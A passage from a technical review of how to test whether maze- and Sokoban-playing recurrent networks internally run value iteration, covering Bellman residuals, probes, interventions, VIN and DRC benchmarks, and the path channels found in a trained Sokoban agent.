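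A front can also start away from the goal. *NeuralSolver* (2024) compared a recurrent network's state at each iteration with its final state to see which parts of a maze had settled. The network appeared to start at the dead ends and work towards the route between agent and goal, which looks more like dead-end filling than value iteration. Moving the agent is a further check, because value iteration computes the same map wherever the agent stands, while the result of dead-end filling depends on the agent's position.

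### The Bellman residual

Value iteration also predicts how each number arises from its neighbours. For a map of values V, the Bellman residual of a cell s is

residual(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ] − V(s)

A cell's residual is the result of one backup minus the cell's current value. It is zero in every cell once the values are correct. The next table gives the residuals for the four-cell corridor, computed from the values after each sweep.

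| After sweep | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In exact value iteration, each cell's residual equals the change in its value at the next sweep. After the second sweep, for example, B has a residual of 0.81, and the third sweep raises its value from 0 to 0.81. An observer can therefore decode the values after one iteration, apply a backup to them and compare the result with the values decoded after the next iteration. The difference, or prediction error, should be zero at every iteration, even while the residuals are still large.

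A low average residual is easy to get by accident. If a corridor has 100 cells and every value is zero, only the cell beside the goal has a residual, so the average is 0.01. The informative cells are those at the front, where values should be changing.

A second trap is fitting the rewards to the decoded values. Any map satisfies the Bellman equation if the observer sets the reward in each cell to V(s) minus γ times the best neighbouring value. The observer should therefore fix the rewards and γ on one set of mazes and measure the residual on another. The probe's scale also matters, because adding 1 to every value in the corridor leaves the order of the cells unchanged but gives A, B and C a residual of −0.1.

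A reachability flood passes the residual test if γ is 1, because it gives every marked cell the value 1, which is the correct undiscounted value of any cell from which the agent can reach the goal. At γ = 0.9, the same map has a residual of −0.1 in every marked cell except the one beside the goal. Breadth-first search passes at any γ if the observer converts its distances into values and sets unreached cells to zero, because in a maze with reliable moves the converted map matches value iteration after every round.

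### Settling, and recovering from a change

Exact value iteration converges, so running the network for longer should not change the decoded values. This is a weak test, because breadth-first search, flooding and dead-end filling also converge.

A network can also solve its mazes without settling. Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net, a recurrent network trained to draw the route through a maze, for more than 3,000 iterations. On 88 of 100 mazes of 19×19 cells, its state ended up alternating between two points, although it solved the mazes. A common stopping rule that waits for successive states to become nearly identical would never have halted it. An observer should check whether the decoded values settle, since activity elsewhere in the memory may have no effect on them.

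An observer learns more by changing something after the values have settled. Suppose left and right are the only moves in the corridor, and the observer overwrites the value of C with 0.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C overwritten | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| One sweep later | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two sweeps later | 0.656 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
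| Three sweeps later | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

C recovers at once because its value depends on D. B drops because its best move led to C, then recovers while A drops. The drop moves away from the goal and disappears. D never changes, because its value is the maximum over its moves and its best move leads to the goal. Raising C to 2 would instead raise D to 1.8, because D's best move would then be back to C. The maximum causes this asymmetry between lowering and raising, and a network that only averaged neighbouring values would not show it.

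Editing the map also has predictable effects. If a wall replaces C, the correct values of A and B become 0, but value iteration approaches 0 slowly because each cell still has a neighbour with an outdated value. Both values are 0.729 after one sweep and 0.656 after two, and they fall by 10% with each further sweep. If the goal instead moves to the left end of the corridor, the order of the values reverses within three sweeps. After the first sweep, the best move from C is still to the right, towards the old goal.

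These predictions apply only if the network keeps its memory and receives the edited map while it is iterating. A VIN receives the reward image in every iteration, but the GPPN that Lee and colleagues tested received the map only at the start, so an observer would have to edit its memory instead.

### Which tests separate which algorithms

| Signature | Value iteration | Breadth-first search | Reachability flood | Dead-end filling | Growing reach alone |
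|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final map ranks cells by distance along open routes | Yes | Yes | No, all marked cells are equal | No | No, at most by straight-line distance |
| Front leaves the goal and goes around walls | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it starts at dead ends | No, it passes through walls |
| Backup predicts the next values | Yes | Yes, after conversion | Only at γ = 1 | No | No |
| Extra iterations change nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
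| Wall added or goal moved after settling | Old values fade or give way | Old distances stay | Old marks stay | Route closes from the new dead ends | Effect passes through walls |
| One cell's value lowered | Dent travels away from the goal and heals | Wrong distance stays | Cell regains its mark, nothing travels | Closing a route cell closes the whole route | Effect spreads in all directions |

An observer can distinguish value iteration from a flood by comparing cells that the front has already passed, since only value iteration ranks them. Mazes with loops help identify dead-end filling, which leaves the loops open because they contain no dead ends. A thin wall with a long way around it distinguishes all the goal-based searches from growing reach.

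Breadth-first search is the hardest alternative to rule out. It matches value iteration in the first four rows of the table, and only edits or unequal rewards distinguish the two. Even edits won't distinguish them if the network recomputes its distances in every round by adding 1 to the smallest neighbouring distance. Such a network would be running value iteration on distances, with a fixed penalty per move instead of discounting, and on ordinary mazes there may be no meaningful difference between the two algorithms.

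In a more capable version of the flood, each cell also stores the direction from which the wave arrived, as in the breadth-first scheme that a GPPN could in principle run. The network can then choose perfect moves without ranking the cells, so a probe for values would fail even though the network had planned the whole route.

### Why a real planner can fail

A VIN might fail these tests even though its designers built value iteration into it. Its latent MDP doesn't have to match the maze, and several of the resulting faults directly affect the signatures.

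In the version of the corridor where the episode doesn't end at the goal, the highest value is at D, next to the goal, and the values converge slowly. D takes 43 sweeps to get within 1% of its limit, more than the 36 iterations Tamar and colleagues used on the largest grids in their published experiments. This corridor would fail a strict test of order and, after 36 iterations, a test of settling, even though every move in it was correct.

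Weak wall penalties could let the front spread into walls. Ishida and Henriques saw some of a VIN's higher values inside obstacles when the agent had to turn and could see only part of the maze. At each step of a test run, they also started the planner from the previous step's values to help it converge within a limited number of iterations. An observer who joined such a run halfway would see no front, because the values would already be in place.

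The residual depends on which rewards and transition rules the observer uses to compute it. The prediction error is zero by construction, even before training, if the observer uses the VIN's own reward image and weights, because the network's update is a backup. If the observer uses the real maze's walls and rewards instead, the error can be large even when the VIN plans well. Only this second version can be applied to a network of unknown design, so a VIN's score on it is the fair standard for comparison.

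GPPNs may fail for other reasons. They do not have to contain values, and a large kernel could move their front several cells per iteration. In the version Lee and colleagues tested, cells exchange a single number, which would be a natural place to look for a value, a distance or a flag.

A researcher should calibrate the tests on networks whose computation is known. A VIN trained on the same mazes is the positive control, and its scores indicate how clearly the tests detect built-in value iteration. An untrained copy of the unknown network is the negative control. It has the same kernel sizes, and its reach grows at the same rate, but it has learned nothing about mazes. Suppose one-step backups explain 80% of the changes in the VIN's decoded values, 75% in the unknown network and 30% in its untrained copy. The 75% would then be good evidence of a backup-like step, even though exact value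 iteration would score much higher. If the untrained copy reached 70%, the unknown network's 75% would be only weak evidence.

CALVIN would be a useful second positive control, because it ranked moves into walls above legal moves in far fewer cells than the VIN did. CALVIN should therefore score higher than the VIN on a test of how well a network handles walls. Programs that run the rival algorithms exactly can serve as further controls, since they show which rivals the tests fail to rule out.

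### What probes and interventions can show

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the probe may have done part of the computation. In the extreme case, a researcher could use a whole VIN as the probe, and it would compute accurate values even if the network being probed only stored a copy of the map.

Simple probes reduce this risk. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to read an agent's future moves from its memory. For each square, the smaller probe received only that square's 32 activations, so with five possible answers it had 160 weights. The larger probe received the surrounding three-by-three block and had 1,440 weights. If the larger probe is hardly more accurate, the information is probably stored at the square itself.

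Bush and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the raw picture of the puzzle as a baseline. In a maze, a linear probe that reads one cell of the raw map can detect only whether the cell is a wall, a goal or open, so it cannot work out a distance. A study of a recurrent network also needs an untrained network with the same number of iterations as a control, because even random convolutions mix information from neighbouring cells, and a probe might extract a rough distance from the mixture.

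The choice of score also matters. Most squares in those puzzles had the same correct answer, "never", so a probe that always gave it would have had high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which scores each answer separately and averages the results. A value probe has a similar problem in large mazes, where most cells are far from the goal and have values close to zero. A correlation over the whole map can be high because the probe distinguishes near cells from far ones, but the agent must choose between adjacent cells, which depends on which has the higher value. Scoring the probe on pairs of adjacent cells would test this directly.

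A researcher has to change the information to find out whether the network uses it. A linear probe has a direction in activation space for each answer, and Bush and colleagues added these directions to the agent's memory at chosen squares to see whether its behaviour changed accordingly. They also tried directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. This control was necessary because, in one set of puzzles, the random directions also produced the intended detour about 30% of the time.

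The same method allows a more detailed prediction for value iteration. Lowering the decoded value of one cell should, one iteration later, lower the values of the cells whose best moves lead there. It should also change the agent's move if the agent was about to go that way. A change in the move alone is weaker evidence, because disturbing a stored direction would have the same effect.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret. The network may keep a second copy of the value and restore the first from it, or the edit may push the activations into a range that never occurs in normal use. The VIN helps here too, because a researcher can edit its value map both directly and through a probe. If the direct edit produces the travelling dent and the probe's edit does not, the probe is at fault.

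### Tests on existing planners

No study published up to 2024 appears to have taken a trained VIN or GPPN and measured its Bellman residual against the real maze, overwritten the value of one cell, or added a wall while the network was running. The existing evidence comes mostly from plots and partial measurements.

For VINs, the evidence mainly covers the shape of the final maps. Lee and colleagues plotted the reward image of a fully trained VIN and found strong penalties at the walls and a large reward at the goal, as in the example Tamar and colleagues published. Ishida and Henriques's comparison of possible and impossible moves comes closest to a quantitative test of the values themselves, and the VIN did poorly on it.

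Zhao and colleagues measured how closely planners trained at their fixed points converged. They used the relative residual, which compares the state with the network's own next update and would be zero once value iteration had converged. In most of the planners it fell to about 0.01 or lower, so another iteration changed the state by roughly 1% of its size or less. In a planner built from transformer layers, it stayed between 0.1 and 1. They suggest that these layers are flexible enough to produce the needed output without an iteration that converges.

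The XLVIN test is the only one of these that decoded values with a probe. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* repeated the regression after each of ten training levels, and the fit after the planning steps was close to perfect every time. The vectors from before those steps already fitted the values fairly well, and they serve as a partial control. But the mazes were small, and on short routes distances can fit almost as well as values, so the result is stronger evidence for a map ordered by distance than for value iteration.

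*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) tested overwriting the memory of recurrent maze solvers that have no built-in planner. It replaced a network's entire memory with zeros after 50 iterations, when the network had already solved the maze. Networks that received the maze again in every iteration solved it a second time. In a separate test, the paper added random noise to the memory after the first iteration. Networks with repeated access to the maze could still solve 13×13 mazes, while networks without it could not.

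Value iteration would recover whether the memory was zeroed or disrupted with noise, since it converges from any starting values. Zeroing the memory rules out few other algorithms, because breadth-first search and flooding can also restart from a blank grid. Noise is a stricter test because a search that never erases its marks would keep the false ones. Overwriting a single cell would show how its value affects its neighbours, which neither test does.

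## Freely trained agents against built-in planners: performance

Guez and colleagues trained VINs and general-purpose recurrent agents with the same reinforcement learning method and compared them on two tasks. The first was navigating grids with obstacles, the kind of task Tamar and colleagues designed the VIN for. The second was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent has to rearrange the map as well as move around it.

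### Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a small walled room and pushes boxes onto target squares. When the agent steps onto a box's square, the box moves one square in the same direction if the square beyond the box is free. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level becomes unsolvable. Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

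Guez and colleagues use levels of ten by ten squares, including a border of walls, with four boxes and four targets. The agent earns a reward of 10 for completing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Episodes last at most 120 steps.

Most experiments used 900,000 randomly generated training levels, known as the unfiltered set. To make a harder "medium" set, Guez and colleagues trained a small agent, reset its memory before every move, and kept only new levels that it failed ten times.

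### The DRC agent

Their main agent was the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). For each move, it works as follows:

1. An encoder with two convolution layers turns the picture of the level into a ten-by-ten grid with 32 numbers per square.
2. A stack of ConvLSTM layers updates its memory from bottom to top. Each layer reads the encoded picture, its own previous output and the output of the layer below, using three-by-three kernels.
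3. The network runs the whole stack again with the same weights. Each run is a tick, and the top layer's output from one tick feeds the bottom layer in the next.
4. After the last tick, a fully connected network reads the whole grid and produces the move probabilities and an estimate of future reward.

DRC(3,3) has three layers and three ticks per move. It also keeps its memory from one move to the next.

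Between ticks, pool-and-inject takes the maximum and mean of each channel over the whole board and passes a weighted combination of them to every square. This could signal to every square at once that an empty target remains somewhere, but not where it is. Information about position travels through the convolutions. Three layers and three ticks give nine convolutions per move, which carry information nine squares, just enough to cross the board. This reach may explain why removing pool-and-inject slowed early learning but did not lower the final score.

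Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with an actor-critic method. The actor outputs the move probabilities, and the critic estimates the discounted future reward. Training makes a move more likely when it leads to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely when it leads to less. The agent sees no correct solutions, and training does not directly reward planning.

| | VIN | DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
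| Memory at each square | One value | 32 channels in each of three layers |
| Update | Maximum over action channels | Gates |
| Weights | Same in every cell and iteration | Same in every square and tick, different in each layer |
| Spread of information | From neighbour to neighbour | From neighbour to neighbour, plus pooled summaries |
| Between moves | Starts again from zero | Keeps its memory |
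| Output | Reads the Q-values at the agent's cell | Reads the whole board |

Both networks keep a grid throughout and repeatedly apply a local step to it. The DRC has no action channels, reward image or value map. Its critic estimates a single value for the whole situation, based on the agent's current behaviour rather than the best possible behaviour.

### Results on navigation

The navigation grids had 32×32 cells and 12 to 24 square obstacles, which could overlap. The table gives the share of grids each network solved.

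| Network | Weights | After 1 million steps | After 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 19,978 | 80% | 97% |
| DRC(3,3) | 4,353,642 | 30% | 99% |
| CNN | 5,159,755 | 3% | 90% |

The VIN learned much faster at first, as expected if its structure suits the task. The DRC later overtook it by two percentage points, with about 200 times as many weights. Lee and colleagues had found a similar final advantage for the GPPN over the VIN.

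The VIN also did far better here than in the 32×32 tests in *Value Propagation Networks*, where the obstacles and training methods were different.

### Results on Sokoban

On Sokoban the order was very different. These are the results on unfiltered test levels:

| Network | Built-in planning | Weights | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 2,042,376 | 80% | 99% |
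| ResNet | None | 52,584,982 | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | None | 2,089,222 | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulated futures | 7,781,269 | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid | None | 2,152,992 | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Tree search | 3,269,065 | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Value iteration | 62,506 | 12% | 56% |

The ResNet is a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections and no memory. I2A learns a model of the game and feeds simulated futures, here 15 steps long, to the network that chooses the move. It solved 90% of levels in its original publication, where its designers trained the game model beforehand and did not hold out test levels.

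All three agents with built-in planning performed worse than the plain CNN. The LSTM without a grid had as many layers and repeats as the DRC and about as many weights, but it solved only 74% of levels, so the DRC's result depended on keeping its memory laid out like the board as well as on recurrence.

Repeating the same weights within a move mattered less. DRC(9,1), a stack of nine different layers that runs once per move, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but reached a similar score. When Guez and colleagues trained both on medium levels, DRC(9,1) scored 94% after a billion steps, against 91.5% for DRC(3,3). In the VIN, by contrast, untying the planning layers' weights lowered success at every data size. However, DRC(9,1) applies the same nine layers at every move, so it is not fully untied.

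### Why a map of agent positions is not enough

In a maze only the agent moves, so its position is the whole state and one value per cell is enough. In Sokoban the state also includes the position of every box. An agent and four identical boxes can be arranged in 712,530 ways in a room with 30 open squares, and each arrangement has its own value, whereas a VIN's value map for a ten-by-ten board holds 100 numbers.

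Four squares lie in a row, with the agent on the first, a box on the second, nothing on the third and a target on the fourth. Two moves to the right solve the puzzle. But a VIN computes its reward image from the current picture and keeps it fixed through all K iterations, so in its latent MDP the agent moves and the box does not. The network therefore cannot predict that the first push will move the box to the third square and the second will move it onto the target.

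The network can still learn to give the second square a high reward whenever a box there has a target further along. This would produce the right move, but the move would come from a learned rule about board patterns, not from the planning iterations. Such rules are likely to fail when the order of pushes matters, for example when one box has to leave a passage before another can get through.

A larger grid could in principle hold the full state. With two coordinates each for the agent and four boxes, it would have ten dimensions and, for an eight-by-eight room, about a billion cells. *Value Iteration Networks on Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2019) reports that large, high-dimensional grids make training slow and memory use high, and its robots have states with far fewer than ten dimensions. Even this grid would not suit an ordinary VIN, which, as Ishida points out, uses the same transitions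 in every cell. The grid's transitions would differ from cell to cell because a move shifts a box only if the box is next to the agent.

The DRC has the same ten-by-ten layout, but each square has 96 memory channels whose meanings are learned in training. The DRC can therefore store information about the routes of several boxes at the squares those boxes will cross, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later found channels that do this.

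### How fair the comparison was

Guez and colleagues had to change the VIN to run it on Sokoban. They gave it the DRC's encoder because the game provides pictures instead of a map. A VIN normally reads out the Q-values at the agent's square, but here it did not receive the agent's position as a separate input. It therefore learned an attention mask, which gives every square a weight between 0 and 1, and added up the weighted Q-values in each action channel. If the mask is spread over several squares, the result mixes in Q-values for squares where the agent is not standing.

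They also put real effort into tuning it. They used two convolution layers where the original had one and tried a second update rule:

new Q̄(a) = R̄ + γ · (W(a) ∗ V̄)

Here ∗ is convolution and γ is a separate discount factor, which the original VIN lacks. They tested 64 combinations of settings on navigation and 102 on Sokoban, varying the update rule, number of iterations and number of action channels, among other things. The reported figures are averages over the five best runs. For the DRC, they averaged five runs with fixed settings tuned on Sokoban.

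The difference in size is harder to dismiss. By the published counts, the DRC has over 30 times as many weights as the VIN on Sokoban. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the agents and counted 1.29 million weights in DRC(3,3) and 3.07 million in the ResNet, rather than the published 52.6 million. The original researchers privately confirmed to them that some of the published counts were typographical errors. In the rebuilt DRC, the layer that reads the flattened board has about 819,000 weights and the three recurrent layers have about 446,000, so the recurrent part alone is seven times the size of the whole VIN. Size cannot be the only factor, since ATreeC had over three million weights and did no better than the VIN. But nobody appears to have tested a DRC as small as the VIN, or a much larger VIN.

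Memory between moves is another difference. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* by training DRC-like agents that ran their stack only once per move. Some carried their memory over to the next move and others reset it. All the agents in the next table used roughly the same computation per move and trained for 50 million steps.

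| Layers | Memory carried over | Memory reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

With one layer, an agent that carried memory from move to move solved 96.2% of levels, while one without memory solved almost none. Memory lets an agent spread its computation over many moves instead of having to finish within one. With a much smaller computing budget, the best agent with memory solved 92.7% of levels and the best without it solved 74.6%.

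A VIN also keeps no memory between moves, so it lacks this advantage. But the 16-layer agent without memory solved 93.0% of levels, far more than the VIN solved after twenty times as much training. The lack of memory can therefore explain only a small part of the VIN's poor score. The most likely causes are the single value per square and the narrow output, perhaps made worse by the network's small size.

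The results also don't show that built-in planning is a handicap in Sokoban. *Thinker* (2023) describes an agent that learns a model of the game and tries out moves in it before acting. Anokhin and colleagues report that it solved 94.5% of test levels after 50 million steps, compared with 91.3% for a DRC(3,3) they trained themselves. Unlike a VIN, *Thinker*'s agent can represent what a push does to a box. *Thinker* also attributes the DRC's strength on Sokoban to built-in assumptions that suit the game. The DRC contains no planning algorithm, but its board-shaped memory and local updates suit a game in which everything happens between neighbouring squares.

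### Behaviour that suggests planning

Guez and colleagues applied their behavioural criteria for planning to the DRC. They first limited training to 10,000 different levels. DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels. For DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. An agent that had merely memorised its training levels would show a large gap, and one would ordinarily expect the bigger network to memorise more.

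Agents trained only on levels with four boxes then had to solve levels with up to seven. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s success rate fell by 3.5 points and DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5. I2A lost 34% in the same test in its original publication.

Guez and colleagues gave the agents extra time by making them stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The picture did not change during these steps, but the network kept running. DRCs then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while an LSTM without a grid did not improve. Since the agents received no new information, the gain must have come from the extra computation.

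Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gain of 4.7% with six thinking steps, and a slight decline beyond sixteen. Most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. It grew a little until about 200 million, then remained steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. The researchers speculate that on medium levels the agent got better at deciding for itself when to take extra time.

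The extra time mostly prevented hasty pushes. On levels that the agent solved only when given six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without those steps. In *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a shorter account of the same work, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues report that with extra time on these levels, the agent placed the first three boxes later but the fourth one sooner.

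### Agents that pace before acting

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their DRC sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Circling could increase its total reward if it helps the network avoid a wrong push, even though every step in their version of the game carries a penalty of 0.1. Six steps of circling lose 0.6 points plus some discounting of later rewards, while one wrong push can forfeit the 10 points for completing the level.

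Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 such cycles on medium levels and found that most began within the first five steps, when a wrong push does the most damage. If the agents were cycling to gain time, giving them time should remove the cycles. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, the researchers stopped the agent just as it was about to begin a cycle and made it stand still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same route as before for at least 30 steps.

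They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As the penalty for standing still shrank, the agents did it more often instead of circling, while the total number of steps spent standing still or circling stayed roughly constant. Some cycles are probably accidental, since a quarter of the early ones still occurred when the agents were given thinking steps. But together these experiments are good evidence that training taught the agents to delay when more computation would help.

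### Why this does not identify the algorithm

Bush and colleagues point out that mechanisms other than internal planning might produce the same behaviour. Even if the agent does plan, these tests don't show which algorithm it uses.

Extra time helps almost any unfinished procedure, such as value iteration, breadth-first search or the gradual repair of a rough first guess. Pacing is further evidence that the agent benefits from the time, but it does not show what the agent computes in that time.

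Bush and colleagues ran a more specific test on levels with one box and target at the far end of a corridor and another box next to a target at the entrance. Pushing the entrance box straight onto its target earned a quick reward but sealed the corridor, so the agent had to move that box aside first. For each of four corridor lengths, they built 80 levels and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half.

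| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Each extra step let the network handle about four more squares of corridor. This is what one would expect if information travelled from the far end to the entrance at a steady speed, as it would in value iteration, breadth-first search or a reachability flood. The speed doesn't show which of these procedures the network used either. Nine convolutions per step could carry information up to nine squares, and any of the procedures might run below that limit, as the network did.

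Taufeeque and colleagues compared the DRC with A*, a search algorithm that examines the most promising positions first. The number of thinking steps the DRC needed for a level did not track the number of positions A* had to examine. This is evidence against the DRC closely imitating A*, at least with the distance estimate they used. It is little evidence for or against value iteration, because value iteration's running time depends on how far values must propagate, not on how many positions a selective search would visit.

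Success rates are even less informative. After two billion steps, the DRC of Taufeeque and colleagues solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels, and their ResNet, which has no memory and repeats no layer, solved 97.9%. The VIN, the only network in these comparisons that certainly contains value iteration, solved 56%.

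## Whether the trained Sokoban network runs value iteration inside

Success rates don't show which algorithm the DRC uses, so researchers looked for it in the activations and weights of trained agents. Bush and colleagues decoded an agent's future moves from its memory and changed its behaviour by editing them. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), revised in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced how the weights of a similar agent produce such plans. These results are good evidence that the agents plan, but not by value iteration. The network stores planned moves instead of values, and it builds paths from the boxes as well as from the targets.

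### Plans in the agent's memory

Bush and colleagues studied a DRC(3,3) agent trained for 250 million steps. They guessed that a network planning in Sokoban would store two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". Both depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could label the squares only after each episode had ended.

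Linear probes that read a single square's activations recovered both the agent's moves and the box pushes. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's summary of the work, reports macro F1 scores above 0.8 for moves and above 0.86 for pushes at every layer. Probes that read the raw board scored only about 0.2 and 0.25. Letting the probes also read neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network stores the information at the square it concerns. The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets.

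The agent's plans also improve when it has more time to compute. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded its plan after each tick. The later plans better predicted the agent's eventual moves, even though the board stayed the same. An agent that looked up a memorised sequence would not be expected to improve in this way. Across checkpoints from the first 50 million training steps, the agent benefited more from extra thinking time as the probes became better at decoding its plans.

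### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move to the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with edits that used random directions.

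| Edited layer | Walking route: probe | Walking route: random | Box route: probe | Box route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions worked better than random ones at every layer, though the margin for box routes at the first layer was modest compared with the variation in the random results. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the edits touched only a few squares but the decoded plan changed along the whole route, so the network had apparently built a new plan around the edits.

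These were simple, hand-made levels. In earlier work, Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise edit on the hard Sokoban levels. Changing a box's planned direction changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously locking the level. Editing the agent's own planned direction worked in at most 20.7% of cases. The plan therefore seems to consist mainly of box movements, from which the network derives the agent's walking.

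These results don't identify the algorithm. The best clue was how the plans formed. In many levels, arrows appeared first beside boxes and targets, then grew towards each other, several paths at a time. Bush and colleagues concluded that this resembles a parallel form of bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two meet. At that stage, their evidence was a collection of examples.

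This part of the analysis is also the hardest to reproduce. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents the trained network and the research question, but no access to the original paper or the web. Over three runs, the teams recovered an average of 8.33 of the paper's 11 main findings. They did well at decoding plans and less well at editing them, and they missed the bidirectional search. The original paper came out in 2025 and may have been in the agents' training data, so the result is only weak independent confirmation of the findings they recovered.

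### Path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues moved from analyzing activations to analyzing weights. They inspected all 96 hidden channels of their DRC(3,3), which has 32 in each of its three layers and was trained for two billion steps. Twenty channels each mark box pushes in a single direction, ten mark agent moves, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the plan is to push a box right from that square.

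The path channels also separate the near future from the distant future. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover roughly ten to fifty steps ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a short-term channel holds the first push and a long-term channel holds the second. After the agent makes the first push, the second moves into a short-term channel.

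To check where the network keeps its plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the accumulated memory of selected channels. They replaced the channels' activations with those the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, starting from a blank memory, so the channels could hold only what the network can work out in one step.

| Channels with erased memory | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
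| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| Random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The fair comparison is between the two groups of 37 channels, and it shows that most of the lasting plan is in the path channels. The smaller drop for the other channels means they also hold something useful.

Eight of the other channels turn the plan into a move. Four isolate the next move at the agent's square, one channel for each direction. The other four spread that signal over the whole board, where the final layer reads it. When the researchers edited these channels to force a different move, the agent made it about 99% of the time. Directly editing the box and agent path channels worked in 88.1% of cases.

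The ConvLSTM's protected memory matters less than its design suggests. Fixing this memory at its average value at the start of every move reduced performance by 21.3%, and doing the same to the forget gate reduced it by only 2.7%. Fixing the layers' outputs left the agent unable to solve any level. The plan therefore passes from one move to the next mainly through the outputs. The convolutions take these outputs as input, so the plan's development can be followed in the kernels.

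### How a path grows

The kernels build a path in roughly these steps:

1. The encoder starts short path segments at boxes, targets and the agent. Segments at a box lead away from it, and segments at a target lead towards it.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen each segment by one square in the same direction. Some work forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets.
3. Turning kernels start a segment in a new direction. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to run straight until something blocks it.
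4. Negative signals at walls, boxes and targets keep paths from running on into them.
5. Where several directions are active at one square, the short-term channels inhibit each other through negative weights until only the strongest remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the last step a winner-takes-all mechanism. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, "down, then right" and "right, then down", both routes appeared at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two moves. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

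The network can also abandon a path. In one 20×20 level, a path growing backward from the target continued straight at a junction, because the weights for going straight are larger. It hit a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. There the channel's activation became strongly negative, and the extension kernels carried the negative signal back along the failed branch. As that branch weakened, the alternative branch at the junction grew until it joined the path coming from the box.

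Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by forcing the activation at the second wall to be positive. The network then kept the failed branch and planned a path straight through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at places where a planned square had lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square's activation turned negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to short-term channels also using negative activations for other purposes, such as competition between directions. The experiment therefore supports pruning well for distant parts of a plan, but less well for the next few moves.

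The mechanism also appears in other training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same inhibition between directions. The automatic labels were imperfect. On the original network, they matched the manual labels for box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%. But errors of that size are unlikely to produce the same pattern each time. In the original network, the inhibition appeared after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of its training.

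### Compared with value iteration

The closest resemblance to value iteration is in the kernels that extend a path backward from a target. Write s₊ for the square to the right of s and s₋ for the square to its left. With correct weights, a VIN computes

Q(right, s) = R(s₊) + γ · the largest Q(a, s₊) over all actions a

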